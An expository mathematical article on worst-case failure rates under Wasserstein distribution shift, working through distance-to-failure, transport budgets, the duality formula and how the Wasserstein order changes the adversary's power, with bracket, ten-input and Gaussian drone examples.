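# Worst-case failure probability under Wasserstein distribution shift and the distance from inputs to failure

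## Failure regions, shifting inputs and transport budgets

The worst-case failure probability under Wasserstein distribution shift is the highest probability that a system fails when its input distribution is within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the original. This distance depends on how much probability has to move and how far. The subject is part of distributionally robust optimization, a branch of operations research that looks for decisions that work acceptably under every probability distribution in a plausible set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should buy when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Georg Pflug and David Wozabal introduced sets of distributions that limit how much probability moves and how far in 2007.

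A test on held-out data estimates how often a system fails on inputs like those in the test, but inputs in actual use often differ. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, trained an interval predictor on data from 12 aircraft flights. It missed 1.36% of fresh points from the same flights and 1.92% of points from four other flights. The difference came from ordinary variation between flights, not tampering. The same problem can arise when engineers design a device on a simulator and then use it in the real world. How much the failure rate could rise depends on which shifts are considered and on how close ordinary inputs already are to inputs that cause failure.

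### Distance to failure

Suppose a shelf bracket breaks under any load of 100 kilograms or more, and an engineer has a record of 100 loads that people put on such brackets. Two were 104 kilograms, one was 95 kilograms, and the heaviest of the other 97 was 75 kilograms.

The *nominal distribution*, P, is the distribution of inputs before any shift. Here it gives each recorded load a weight of 1%. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) recommends this equal weighting when a sample is the analyst's only information about the distribution. The *failure region*, A, is the set of inputs on which the system fails, here all loads of 100 kilograms or more. The *nominal failure rate* is the probability of A under P, here 2%.

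That rate counts loads of 95 kilograms and 10 kilograms equally as successes, but they differ in their *distance to failure*. This distance, written d(x), is the length of the smallest change that takes the input x into the failure region. It is 5 for the load of 95 kilograms, 25 for the load of 75, and zero for the two loads that already break the bracket. In general, d(x) is the smallest value of ‖x − a‖ over all points a in A, where ‖·‖ is the norm the analyst has chosen to measure changes to an input.

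In *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016), Blanchet and Murthy use a slightly more general form of d(x), the lowest cost of moving one unit of probability from x into A. Their simplest example is a threshold on the real line, like the bracket's. They require A to be closed, so its edge counts as failure. The bracket meets this condition because it breaks at exactly 100 kilograms. Writers on engineering and planning problems often use the terms "safe set" and "unsafe set", as *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) does. The distance from a data point to the unsafe set is the same d(x).

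An input can be a whole trajectory rather than a single number. In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) follow the state of a moving system up to time step 25 and, for each step, estimate a region that should contain the state. A trajectory belongs to the failure region A if the state leaves its estimated region at any step. The definition of d(x) stays the same, but A can no longer be drawn on a page, and the distance may be hard to compute.

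### Moving probability

A *transport plan* specifies how much probability to move from each starting point to each destination to turn a distribution P into a new distribution Q. Mathematically, it is a joint distribution over pairs (start, destination) in which the starts follow P and the destinations follow Q.

Suppose the load of 95 kilograms becomes a load of 100. This plan moves 1% of the probability a distance of 5 and leaves the rest where it is, so the average distance moved is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The failure rate rises from 2% to 3%. Another plan reaches the same Q by moving the load of 75 up to 100 and the load of 95 down to 75, but its average distance is 0.01 × 25 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.45. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the smallest average distance among all plans that reach Q, here 0.05.

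For a general order p of at least 1, the definition is

W_p(P, Q) = ( lowest average of ‖x − y‖^p over all plans )^(1/p),

where x is the start and y the destination. The same move costs more as the order rises. At order 2 the average squared distance is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, and its square root is 0.5. At infinite order the share of probability that moves drops out of the calculation, and what remains is the smallest achievable limit on any single move, which is 5.

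The *Wasserstein ball* of radius ε around P contains every distribution Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε. The radius is the *transport budget*, and it has the same units as the inputs. If the inputs are loads in kilograms, a budget of 0.05 at order 1 allows them to change by up to 0.05 kilograms on average. Because the distance never falls as p increases, a given ε permits fewer shifts at a higher order.

One way to set ε is by the sampling error in P. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), choose the radius so that the ball around the sample contains the true distribution with a stated probability, such as 95%. The highest failure rate in the ball is then an upper confidence bound on the true failure rate. The data needed for a small radius grows quickly with the number of input dimensions, m. According to the 2019 tutorial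 by Kuhn and colleagues, the order-1 distance between a sample of N points and the true distribution shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m), so halving it takes about 2^m times as much data, or roughly a thousand times as much at m = 10.

The budget can also be set from knowledge of the shift. Any transport plan from P to Q, optimal or not, gives an upper bound on the distance between them, and Blanchet and Murthy recommend calibrating the budget this way. In one simulation, Pantazis and Chong moved the average starting position of their system from (0, 0) to (0.01, −0.01), slightly widened the spread of starting positions and made the random disturbances slightly larger. A budget of 0.0243 was enough to cover the change.

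Transport is one of several ways to measure a shift, and it suits failures that the original data do not contain. The best-known alternative, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares the likelihoods that two distributions assign to the same points, and it is infinite if Q puts probability where P has none. The distributions in a Kullback-Leibler ball around the 100 recorded loads can give more probability to the loads of 104 kilograms, but none to a load of 98 or 100, which nobody recorded. If all the recorded loads were below 100, every distribution in the ball would have a failure rate of zero, however large its radius. Blanchet and Murthy point out that two models can produce the same samples with high probability and still have an infinite divergence between them. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any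 event, stays finite. But moving a load from 95 to 100 adds as much to this distance as moving one from 10 to 100, so it does not reflect how close a load was to failure.

### Keeping the labels fixed

Whether a classifier fails depends on both the input and its label, so the failure region is the set of pairs (x, y) for which the classifier's answer on input x differs from the correct label y. If transport could change labels as freely as images, the smallest change that produces an error might be to relabel a photograph of a cat as "dog". The classifier would still answer "cat", and this would count as a failure even though the image had not changed.

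A label-preserving cost closes the loophole. The cost of moving (x, y) to (x′, y′) is ‖x − x′‖ if the labels agree and infinite if they differ. Kuhn and colleagues allow infinite transport costs in their 2024 survey, so this cost fits the general theory. For a correctly classified image, the distance to failure is then the length of the smallest change to the image that makes the classifier answer incorrectly. This matches how people usually study attacks on classifiers. As Campi and colleagues observe, the adversary typically corrupts the input and leaves the true answer alone, as when someone puts a sticker on a traffic sign.

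Because the labels are fixed, no transport plan with a finite transport cost can change the share of each class, so the ball excludes a shift in which cats become more common. Each image also keeps its original label however far it moves. A large enough change could turn a handwritten 3 into a clear 8, and the answer "8" would still count as an error. The convention makes sense only for changes too small to alter what the image shows.

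*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) defends against "Wasserstein adversarial examples", which move pixel intensity around within one image. Wasserstein distribution shift is different because it moves probability from one input to another.

### Three failure rates

These definitions give a system three failure rates to compare. Campi and colleagues define these rates, calling them risk, adversarial risk and out-of-distribution risk, and Pantazis and Chong extend them to trajectories.

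| Rate | Definition | For the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal failure rate | Probability of A under P | 2% |
| Pointwise robust failure rate at radius r | Share of inputs with d(x) ≤ r | 2% at r = 0.05; 3% at r = 5 |
| Worst-case failure rate with budget ε | Highest probability of A under any distribution in the Wasserstein ball | At least 3% at order 1 with ε = 0.05 |

The pointwise robust rate and the worst-case rate at order 1 are easy to confuse because both let inputs change by a limited amount. The pointwise robust rate lets each input change by at most r, and one input's unused allowance cannot be transferred to another. An allowance of 0.05 kilograms per load breaks no more brackets, because no load on an unbroken bracket is within 0.05 kilograms of the limit. The worst-case rate at order 1 pools the allowance across inputs, so the whole budget goes to the one load that can reach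 100 kilograms, and the other ninety-nine loads stay the same.

So a classifier that withstands every change of size 0.05 to every one of its inputs may still do badly under a shift whose *average* size is 0.05. A low pointwise rate at a larger radius does help. Campi and colleagues prove that, at order 1, the worst-case failure rate is at most the pointwise robust rate at radius R plus ε/R, for any positive R. The second term covers probability that moves farther than R, because a budget of ε allows at most a share ε/R of the probability to move that far. For the bracket, R = 20 gives 3% + 0.05/20, or 3.25%. The plan that moves the load of 95 already achieves 3%, so the worst-case rate is between 3% and 3.25%. The distances d(x) under P determine it exactly.

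An experiment in the same paper shows that the failure rate depends on which probability the transport budget is used to move. Campi and colleagues drew 500 random points from a disk of radius 1, took the smallest convex shape containing them all, and counted any new point outside that shape as a failure. They then allowed a shift of 0.001 at order 1. They first tried to raise the failure rate by moving the probability in a thin ring along the rim of the disk out to the rim itself, which gave a failure rate of 7.19%. Much of that probability was already outside the shape, so moving it added no failures. They then used the same budget to move only the probability just inside the shape's boundary to just outside it, which gave a failure rate of 11.78%.

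## A test set of ten inputs: how the worst-case failure rate is computed

A test set of ten inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Each input has a weight of 10%, and the distances to failure are

0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3.

The input at distance 0 already fails, so the nominal failure rate is 10%. The transport budget is 0.1 at order 1, which lets the inputs move by 0.1 on average. The inputs could be loads, images or trajectories, because the calculation uses only the list of distances.

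### Moving the nearest inputs first

The worst case is the shift an adversary would choose to cause as many failures as possible. The adversary either moves an input exactly as far as the nearest failing point or leaves it where it is, because moving it only part of the way uses budget without adding a failure, and moving it further wastes budget. Moving all the probability on an input at distance d from failure uses 0.1 × d of the budget, so the inputs nearest to failure use the least.

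| Distance to failure | Cost of moving the whole input | Probability moved | Budget left | Failure rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None needed | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 10% | 0.08 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 10% | 0.04 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 8% | 0 | 38% |
| 1 or more | 0.10 or more | None | 0 | 38% |

Moving all the probability on the input at distance 0.5 would use 0.05 of the allowed Wasserstein distance, but only 0.04 remains, so the adversary moves four-fifths of that probability. This puts 8% on a failing version of the input and leaves 2% on the original. If each test input stands for many similar inputs in actual use, 80% of the inputs like this one shift and 20% do not.

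Other ways of using the same budget produce fewer failures. An adversary who first moves the input at distance 0.5 and then the one at 0.4 has 0.01 left, enough to move half of the input at 0.2, and the failure rate reaches only 35%. Using the whole budget on an input at distance 3 gives a rate of 13.3%. Moving every input by 0.1 adds no failures.

We can prove by a swap argument that no order is better than nearest first. Suppose a plan moves some probability from distance 1 while some probability at distance 0.4 stays in place. Moving slightly less from distance 1 and the same amount more from distance 0.4 leaves the failure rate unchanged but requires less transport. The adversary can then use the leftover transport to cause more failures, so the original plan was not the best one.

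Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, identify this as a fractional knapsack problem. In such a problem, a hiker fills a bag that has a weight limit, choosing among items of different values and weights, and can take part of an item, as with flour or rice. The hiker does best by packing the items with the highest value per kilogram first. Here an item's value is the probability on an input, and its weight is that probability times the distance to failure, d. The value per unit of budget is therefore 1/d, whatever the probability, so taking the nearest inputs first is also right when the inputs have unequal probabilities.

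For N equally weighted inputs, *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* gives the worst-case failure rate in closed form. We add the inputs' distances to failure in increasing order, stopping before the sum exceeds Nε. If the sum includes j distances, and the remainder of Nε is a fraction f of the next distance, the rate is (j + f)/N. In the example, Nε is 1. The distances 0, 0.2 and 0.4 add up to 0.6, and adding 0.5 would give 1.1, so j is 3 and f is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The worst-case failure rate is therefore 3.8/10.

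The same steps work at any finite order p if we replace each distance with its p-th power and ε with ε^p. At order 2, the budget of 0.1 allows an average squared distance of 0.01. Moving the input at distance 0.2 uses 0.004, and the remaining 0.006 is enough to move 3.75% of probability at distance 0.4, so the worst-case failure rate is 23.75%. By the same calculation, the bracket's worst-case failure rate is exactly 3%, because moving the load of 95 kilograms uses up the whole budget of 0.05.

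An engineer who reruns a test set would change whole inputs, not split them. If the adversary also had to move each of the ten inputs whole, the worst-case failure rate would be 30%. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) relates the two versions by replacing each input with K identical copies that share its weight. An adversary who moves only whole copies reaches 35% with two copies of each input and 38% with five. In general, the whole-copy rate is below the rate with splitting by less than the weight of one copy. For a test set of 10,000 images, splitting therefore raises the rate by less than 0.01 percentage points, even without copies.

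Gao and Kleywegt also prove that a worst-case distribution never needs to split more than one input, so it has at most N + 1 points. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (Bomze, De Vicente and Küçükyavuz, 2026) cites this description as well known and builds on it for a class of problems that includes choosing an investment portfolio.

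### A formula for any nominal distribution

Sorting works for a finite list. For a nominal distribution of any kind, including a continuous one, Blanchet and Murthy prove that if the failure region A is closed, then

worst-case failure rate = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λε^p + E[max(0, 1 − λd(X)^p)] },

where E is the average over inputs X drawn from P.

Suppose the adversary has no fixed budget and instead incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of transport cost, with a reward of 1 for each unit of probability that ends in the failure region. Moving an input at distance d then adds 1 − λd^p to the adversary's score per unit of probability, and the adversary moves it only if this is positive. The second term of the formula is the adversary's average score. The first term, λε^p, is the penalty for using the whole of the actual budget.

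For the ten inputs at order 1, several prices give the following totals:

| λ | λε | Average of max(0, 1 − λd) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 38% |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 60% |

At λ = 2, the inputs at distances 0, 0.2 and 0.4 contribute 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The input at 0.5 and all those farther away contribute zero. The contributions add up to 1.8, which averages to 0.18 over the ten inputs. Adding 0.20 gives 0.38, the same 38% rate that the adversary reached by moving the nearest inputs first.

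### Why no allowed shift exceeds the formula

One half of the theorem has a short proof. Pick any λ ≥ 0 and any distribution Q in the Wasserstein ball. Because W_p(P, Q) is at most ε, some transport plan turns P into Q with an average p-th power of distance of at most ε^p. Write x for a starting point in this plan and y for its destination. Every such pair satisfies

1[y in A] ≤ λ‖x − y‖^p + max(0, 1 − λd(x)^p),

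where the left side is 1 if y lies in the failure region and 0 if it does not.

This holds when the destination y is outside A, because the left side is 0 and the right side is never negative. When y is inside A, the move from x to y is at least d(x) long, since d(x) is the shortest distance from x to any point of A. The right side is then at least λd(x)^p + 1 − λd(x)^p = 1.

Next, average both sides over the whole plan. The left side becomes Q(A), the failure rate under Q. On the right, the first term becomes at most λε^p, and the second becomes an average over P because the starting points follow P. So

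Q(A) ≤ λε^p + E[max(0, 1 − λd(X)^p)].

The argument holds for any choice of Q and λ, so the failure rate of every distribution in the ball is at most the smallest value of the right side over all λ. In optimization, this inequality is called weak duality.

An analyst who has not found the best λ still has a valid bound. In the example, λ = 1 gives a bound of 39% on the worst-case failure rate, only one percentage point too high. The bound of Campi and colleagues, the pointwise robust failure rate at radius R plus ε/R, also follows from weak duality. It comes from setting p = 1 and λ = 1/R and counting every input within R of failure as a full failure instead of as 1 − d/R. Because of this rounding up, no choice of R brings their bound below 45% for the ten inputs.

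### Why the formula is exact

Weak duality allows the formula to exceed the worst-case failure rate. For the ten inputs the formula is exact, because one of the adversary's plans reaches 38% and setting λ = 2 shows that no plan can exceed that.

The value λ = 2 is 1/0.5, where 0.5 is the distance to failure of the input at which the budget runs out. If a failure counts as 1 and the adversary subtracts λ times the distance moved, it does equally well moving that input or leaving it in place. The nearest-first plan moves nearer inputs by exactly d(x), leaves farther ones in place, and uses the whole budget, so both inequalities in the proof hold with equality. Blanchet and Murthy show that these conditions identify a worst-case plan in general: every move must maximize the loss minus λ times the distance moved, and the plan must use the whole budget unless λ is zero.

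A proof for general distributions has to do without a sorted list. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found a short one by looking at how the worst-case failure rate changes with the budget. For the ten inputs at order 1, it changes like this:

| Budget ε | Worst-case failure rate at the end of the range | Percentage points added per 0.01 of budget |
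|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | 20% | 5 |
| 0.02 to 0.06 | 30% | 2.5 |
| 0.06 to 0.11 | 40% | 2 |
| 0.11 to 0.31 | 60% | 1 |
| 0.31 to 0.71 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 0.71 to 1.31 | 100% | 0.33 |

Each extra unit of budget adds no more failures than the one before, so the curve is concave. This holds for any nominal distribution. If two shifted distributions have transport costs b₁ and b₂, an equal mixture of them costs at most the average of b₁ and b₂, and its failure rate is the average of theirs. The worst-case rate at the average cost is therefore at least the average of the two worst-case rates, so the curve is concave. The cost here is the average p-th power of distance, so at order p the curve is concave in ε^p.

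A concave curve is the lower edge of all the straight lines that lie on or above it. Among lines with slope λ, the lowest one that stays on or above the curve meets the vertical axis at the largest value of "failure rate minus λ times transport cost" that any shift can achieve. Finding this value is the problem of an adversary who faces a penalty of λ per unit of transport cost instead of a fixed budget. Without a shared budget, moving one input doesn't limit how far the others can move, so the adversary can decide on each input separately. The largest value is therefore E[max(0, 1 − λd(X)^p)]. Adding λε^p gives the line's height at the actual budget, and minimizing over all slopes gives the formula. In the table, the curve has slope 2 at a budget of 0.1, which matches the penalty found earlier.

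The technical step in this argument is letting the adversary decide on each input separately. With infinitely many inputs, these decisions must combine into a valid transport plan. Zhang and colleagues call this requirement the interchangeability principle and prove that their general version of the formula holds at every positive budget if and only if the principle holds for every positive Lagrange multiplier.

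Gao and Kleywegt independently proved a similar duality result and posted it a few days after Blanchet and Murthy's first version. Their costs are powers d^p of a metric, for any p of at least 1, while Blanchet and Murthy allow more general costs. They also use the slope of the formula in λ to construct distributions as close as desired to the worst case. In the ten-input example, this slope is the budget minus the cost of moving to failure every input that is nearer to it than 1/λ. Just below λ = 2, this includes the input at distance 0.5 and the total cost is 0.11, so the slope is −0.01. Just above λ = 2, that input is excluded and the cost is 0.06, so the slope is +0.04. The minimum is therefore at λ = 2, where the budget of 0.10 lies between the two costs. The adversary moves all the nearer inputs and uses the remaining 0.04 to move part of the probability on the input at 0.5.

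Blanchet and Murthy objected that Gao and Kleywegt's proof appeared to assume that closed balls are compact, which holds in ordinary finite-dimensional space but not in spaces of continuous paths. Zhang and colleagues later compared that proof with Blanchet and Murthy's and described the two as similarly general.

### The threshold distance

The *threshold distance*, t, is the distance up to which the worst-case shift moves inputs into the failure region before the budget runs out. For the ten inputs, t is 0.5. The best value of λ is 1/t^p, so t and the best λ determine each other.

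If P is continuous in the sense that no single positive distance to failure has positive probability, the adversary never has to split anything. The worst-case failure rate is then

P(d(X) ≤ t), where t satisfies E[d(X)^p; d(X) ≤ t] = ε^p.

E[d(X)^p; d(X) ≤ t] is the average of d(X)^p over all inputs, with those farther than t from the failure region counted as zero. It is the average p-th power of the distance moved when every input within t of the region is moved the shortest distance into it.

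Suppose the Wasserstein order is 1 and distances to failure are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the nominal failure rate is zero. Moving every input within distance t of failure to the nearest failure point uses t²/2 of the budget. A budget of 0.02 gives t = 0.2, and 20% of inputs are within that distance, so the worst-case failure rate is 20%.

If ε^p is at least E[d(X)^p], the adversary can move every input to failure, so the worst-case failure rate is 1 and the optimal λ is 0. This requires a budget of 0.5 in the example with evenly spread distances, and 1.31 for the ten inputs, which is their average distance.

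The worst-case failure rate is the nominal probability of an enlarged failure region, which contains every point within t of the original region. Blanchet and Murthy stress that this is convenient, because an analyst who can simulate the nominal distribution never has to search through other distributions.

Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, turn this into an algorithm for normally distributed inputs, convex failure regions and order 2. They first estimate the threshold distance by simulation and then the probability of the enlarged region. Both steps can involve events that ordinary simulation almost never produces, so their method draws samples close to the enlarged region and weights each one to correct for the oversampling. It uses the same random draws for both steps. As the distance r from the center of the distribution to the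 failure region grows, the nominal failure rate falls exponentially, but they prove that the worst-case failure rate eventually falls no faster than about ε²/r².

### When many inputs share the threshold distance

The expression P(d(X) ≤ t) can overstate the worst-case failure rate when a distance has positive probability. For the ten inputs, it gives P(d(X) ≤ 0.5) = 40% instead of 38%, because it counts the full probability of the input at distance 0.5.

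Blanchet and Murthy handle this with a randomized move. The adversary moves every input nearer than t, leaves every input farther than t, and moves each input at exactly t with probability p. Here p is the budget left after moving the nearer inputs, divided by the budget needed to move every input at distance t.

If the budget for the ten inputs rises to 0.2, moving every input less than 1 from failure uses 0.11 and gives a failure rate of 40%. Moving both inputs at distance 1 would require another 0.2, but only 0.09 remains, so each moves with probability 0.09/0.2 = 0.45. This adds 0.45 × 20% = 9 percentage points, bringing the failure rate to 49%. The adversary could get the same rate by moving 90% of the probability on one of these two inputs and leaving the other alone, so a worst-case distribution need not be unique.

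In general, for a positive threshold distance,

worst-case failure rate = P(d(X) < t) + (ε^p − E[d(X)^p; d(X) < t]) / t^p.

The second term is the leftover budget divided by the cost per unit of probability at the threshold distance.

### What the theorem assumes

Besides a closed failure region, Blanchet and Murthy's theorem requires a cost that is zero only when an input does not move. The cost must also be lower semicontinuous, which means that if a sequence of moves approaches a limiting move, the cost of the limiting move is at most the limit of their costs. Any power of a norm meets this condition. The inputs can belong to any complete separable metric space, including spaces of ordinary vectors and many spaces of random paths.

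An example from Zhang and colleagues shows that the formula can give the wrong rate at zero budget when the failure region is not closed. All the nominal probability is at the number 0, and the system fails at every other number, so the nominal failure rate is 0. But the formula gives 1 even at zero budget, because there are failing points arbitrarily close to 0, which puts 0 at distance 0 from the failure region. With any positive budget, the true worst-case rate is also 1, because the adversary can move all the probability a tiny distance to a failing point.

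In ordinary finite-dimensional space, whether the boundary counts as failure matters only when the budget is zero. Gao and Kleywegt prove that adding the boundary to the failure region leaves the worst-case probability unchanged, since the adversary can stop just past the boundary instead of on it. They also state this for a zero budget, but the example of Zhang and colleagues shows that it fails there.

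Blanchet and Murthy's theorem assumes finite costs, so the label-preserving cost for classifiers needs a more general theorem, such as that of Zhang and colleagues.

### Only the distances matter

The formula depends on the nominal distribution and the failure region only through d(X), a single number for each input. Two systems with the same distribution of distances therefore have the same worst-case failure rate at every budget, even if one system's input is a single load and the other's is an image with a million pixels. The number of dimensions still matters for finding d(x), which can be much harder than the rest of the calculation.

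Raising any input's distance to failure never increases the worst-case failure rate, because max(0, 1 − λd^p) never increases with d. So when the exact distances are unknown, replacing each one with a proved lower bound gives an upper bound on the worst-case failure rate, and replacing each one with the distance to a known failure gives a lower bound.

How much an improvement lowers the worst-case failure rate depends on how close the input is to failure. In the example with a budget of 0.1, moving an input from distance 3 to 300 doesn't change the worst-case rate, while moving the input at 0.5 to 1 lowers it from 38% to 34%. An engineer could instead repair the one failing input so that it passes at a distance of 0.2. The nominal failure rate would then fall from 10% to zero, but the worst-case rate would fall only to 34%, because the adversary can make the repaired input fail again by moving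 it just 0.2.

A system with more nominal failures can have a lower worst-case rate. Suppose a second system fails on two of the ten inputs and has a distance of 2 for each of the other eight. Its nominal failure rate is 20%, twice that of the first system. A budget of 0.1 adds 0.1/2 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so its worst-case rate is 25%, compared with 38% for the first system. At a budget of zero the first system is better, so the better choice depends on how large a shift the engineer expects. The engineer can also set a tolerable failure rate and solve for the largest budget that a design can withstand.

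### Very small budgets

Suppose a system passes every input in a finite test set, and the smallest distance to failure is η. If the budget is too small to move all the probability at that distance, the adversary spends all of it there, and the worst-case failure rate is

(ε/η)^p.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove the order-1 version, which also covers test sets with nominal failures. The worst-case failure rate is then the nominal failure rate plus ε/η, where η is now the smallest distance to failure among the inputs that pass. For the ten inputs this gives 10% + ε/0.2, which is correct for budgets ε up to 0.02.

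When no nominal input fails, (ε/η)^p is no longer exact for larger budgets, but it is still an upper bound. Setting λ = 1/η^p in the formula makes the second term zero, because no input is closer than η to failure, and leaves (ε/η)^p. At order 1 the bound is ε/η, which has the form of a Lipschitz bound with constant 1/η.

The range of budgets for which the expression is exact shrinks as the test set grows. If the N inputs are equally weighted and exactly one is nearest to failure, the range ends at η/N^(1/p). For 10,000 images and η = 0.5, that limit is 0.00005 at order 1 and 0.005 at order 2.

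The expression gives the worst-case failure rate for the test set, which can differ from the population's. For example, the population whose distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 can be represented by ten equally weighted inputs at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. At order 1 with a budget of 0.02, the ten inputs give a worst-case failure rate of 20%, the same as the population. With a budget of 0.001, they give 0.001/0.05, or 2%, while the population's rate is about 4.5%. The population's rate is higher because it includes inputs closer to failure than 0.05, and moving those to failure uses less of the budget. Ho-Nguyen and Wright restrict their result to distributions with finitely many points because the smallest distance to failure is zero under most continuous distributions.

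## A Gaussian safety margin: which adversary each order of the distance describes

With a transport budget of 0.1, the ten test inputs had a worst-case failure rate of 38% at order 1 and 23.75% at order 2. At infinite order the rate was 10%, the same as the nominal rate, because no passing input was within 0.1 of failure. Each order gives the adversary different powers, which are easier to compare when distances to failure vary continuously.

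Suppose a delivery drone regularly flies past a long, flat wall, and a flight fails if the drone touches it. The drone's position as it passes follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution across flights. The *signed margin*, M, is its distance from the wall in meters, counted as negative if the flight path leads into the wall. M has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.

The same calculation applies to any system with Gaussian inputs and a linear failure boundary, in any number of dimensions. If the system fails when w·x ≤ c, the signed margin of an input x is M = (w·x − c)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is normal, so M is normal. The distance from x to failure is M if M is positive and zero otherwise.

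Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The nominal failure rate is P(M ≤ 0) = Φ(−3) = 0.135%, or about one flight in 740.

### Three failure rates from one budget

At infinite order with a budget of 0.1, no input can move more than 0.1 meters. The flights that can end at the wall are therefore exactly those with a margin of 0.1 meters or less, and the worst-case failure rate is P(M ≤ 0.1) = Φ(−2.9) = 0.187%.

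At a finite order p, the adversary moves every flight up to the threshold distance t, where the budget runs out:

∫₀ᵗ m^p φ(m − 3) dm = 0.1^p.

For order 1, we substitute z = m − 3 and use the fact that zφ(z) is the derivative of −φ(z). The condition becomes

3[Φ(t − 3) − Φ(−3)] + φ(3) − φ(t − 3) = 0.1.

The solution is t = 1.629, where the left side is 3 × (0.08514 − 0.00135) + 0.00443 − 0.15580 = 0.1000. The worst-case failure rate is Φ(1.629 − 3) = 8.51%.

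For order 2, integrating by parts once more gives

10[Φ(t − 3) − Φ(−3)] + 3φ(3) − (t + 3)φ(t − 3) = 0.01.

Here t = 0.974, and the three terms are 0.20032, 0.01330 and −0.20362, which add up to 0.0100. The worst-case failure rate is Φ(0.974 − 3) = 2.14%.

| Order | Longest move needed (m) | Share of flights moved to the wall | Average move over all flights (m) | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
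| Infinite | 0.10 | 0.05% | 0.00003 | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 2.00% | 0.013 | 2.14% |
| 1 | 1.63 | 8.38% | 0.10 | 8.51% |

The same budget multiplies the nominal failure rate by 63 at order 1, 16 at order 2 and 1.4 at infinite order. Finite orders above 2 give rates between those for order 2 and infinite order. At order 4, for example, the rate is about 0.64%.

### What each adversary can do

As in the bracket example, the infinite-order adversary has a separate allowance for each flight, while the order-1 adversary can pool the allowances. If it leaves 92% of flights alone, the order-1 adversary can move the other 8% by an average of 1.2 meters, and some of them by 1.63 meters.

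The order-2 adversary also has a pooled budget, but a move uses up budget in proportion to the square of its length. The order-1 adversary can move 10% of flights by one meter. With the same budget, the order-2 adversary can move only 1% of flights that far, because the average squared distance is limited to 0.01 square meters. Short moves use relatively little of the budget, so this adversary concentrates on flights within a meter of the wall.

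Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, call the order p an index of "image-wise flexibility". Each step of their attack on image classifiers moves an image by a distance proportional to the size of its loss gradient raised to the power 1/(p − 1). The gradient measures how fast the classifier's loss rises as the image changes. At infinite order the power is zero, so every image moves equally far. At order 2 the distance is proportional to the gradient, and as the order approaches 1, nearly all the budget goes to the images with the steepest gradients.

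### Why a lower order never gives a lower rate

The rates rank the same way for every nominal distribution and every failure region. To see why, take any transport plan and let D be the distance that a randomly chosen unit of probability moves. The variance of D is E[D²] − (E[D])², which is never negative, so E[D] ≤ √E[D²]. √E[D²] can't exceed the longest move in the plan. The plan's transport distance therefore never decreases as the order goes from 1 to 2 to infinity.

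The plan that is optimal at order 2 moves mass an average distance of at most W₂, and another plan may have a smaller average, so W₁ ≤ W₂. The same argument gives W₂ ≤ W_∞. For any finite orders p ≤ q, Jensen's inequality for the convex function u^(q/p) gives W_p ≤ W_q.

The balls of radius 0.1 around P are therefore nested, with the infinite-order ball inside the order-2 ball and the order-2 ball inside the order-1 ball, as Pydi and Jog (2019) point out in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*. The highest failure rate in a ball is at least as high as in any ball inside it. For the drone, the order-1 ball is strictly larger than the order-2 ball, since it contains a distribution with a failure rate of 8.51%, while the order-2 ball contains none above 2.14%.

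### Infinite order and standard adversarial testing

In standard adversarial testing, a tester looks for a failure within ε of each test input to measure the pointwise robust failure rate. This rate equals the worst-case failure rate at infinite order if the failure region A is closed and the inputs are finite-dimensional vectors.

If a distribution Q is within ε of P at infinite order, some transport plan turns P into Q without moving anything farther than ε. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) cites a theorem that such a plan always exists, although the definition of the distance only guarantees plans that come arbitrarily close to this limit. Everything that ends in A started within ε of it, so Q(A) is at most P(d(X) ≤ ε). Moving every input with d(x) ≤ ε to a nearest failing point and leaving the rest alone gives a distribution in the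 ball whose failure rate is exactly this bound.

Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved a version for general losses. They treat the pointwise adversary's changes as a transport plan. Since no change is longer than ε, the average p-th power of the lengths is at most ε^p, so the plan is allowed at every order. The pointwise adversary is therefore never stronger than the Wasserstein adversary with the same ε, and at infinite order the two are equally strong. The proposition proves only that a finite-order adversary is at least as strong as the pointwise one, although Bai and colleagues cite it for the claim that such an adversary is "strictly stronger". The two tie if every input is within ε of failure, because both then reach a failure rate of 100%.

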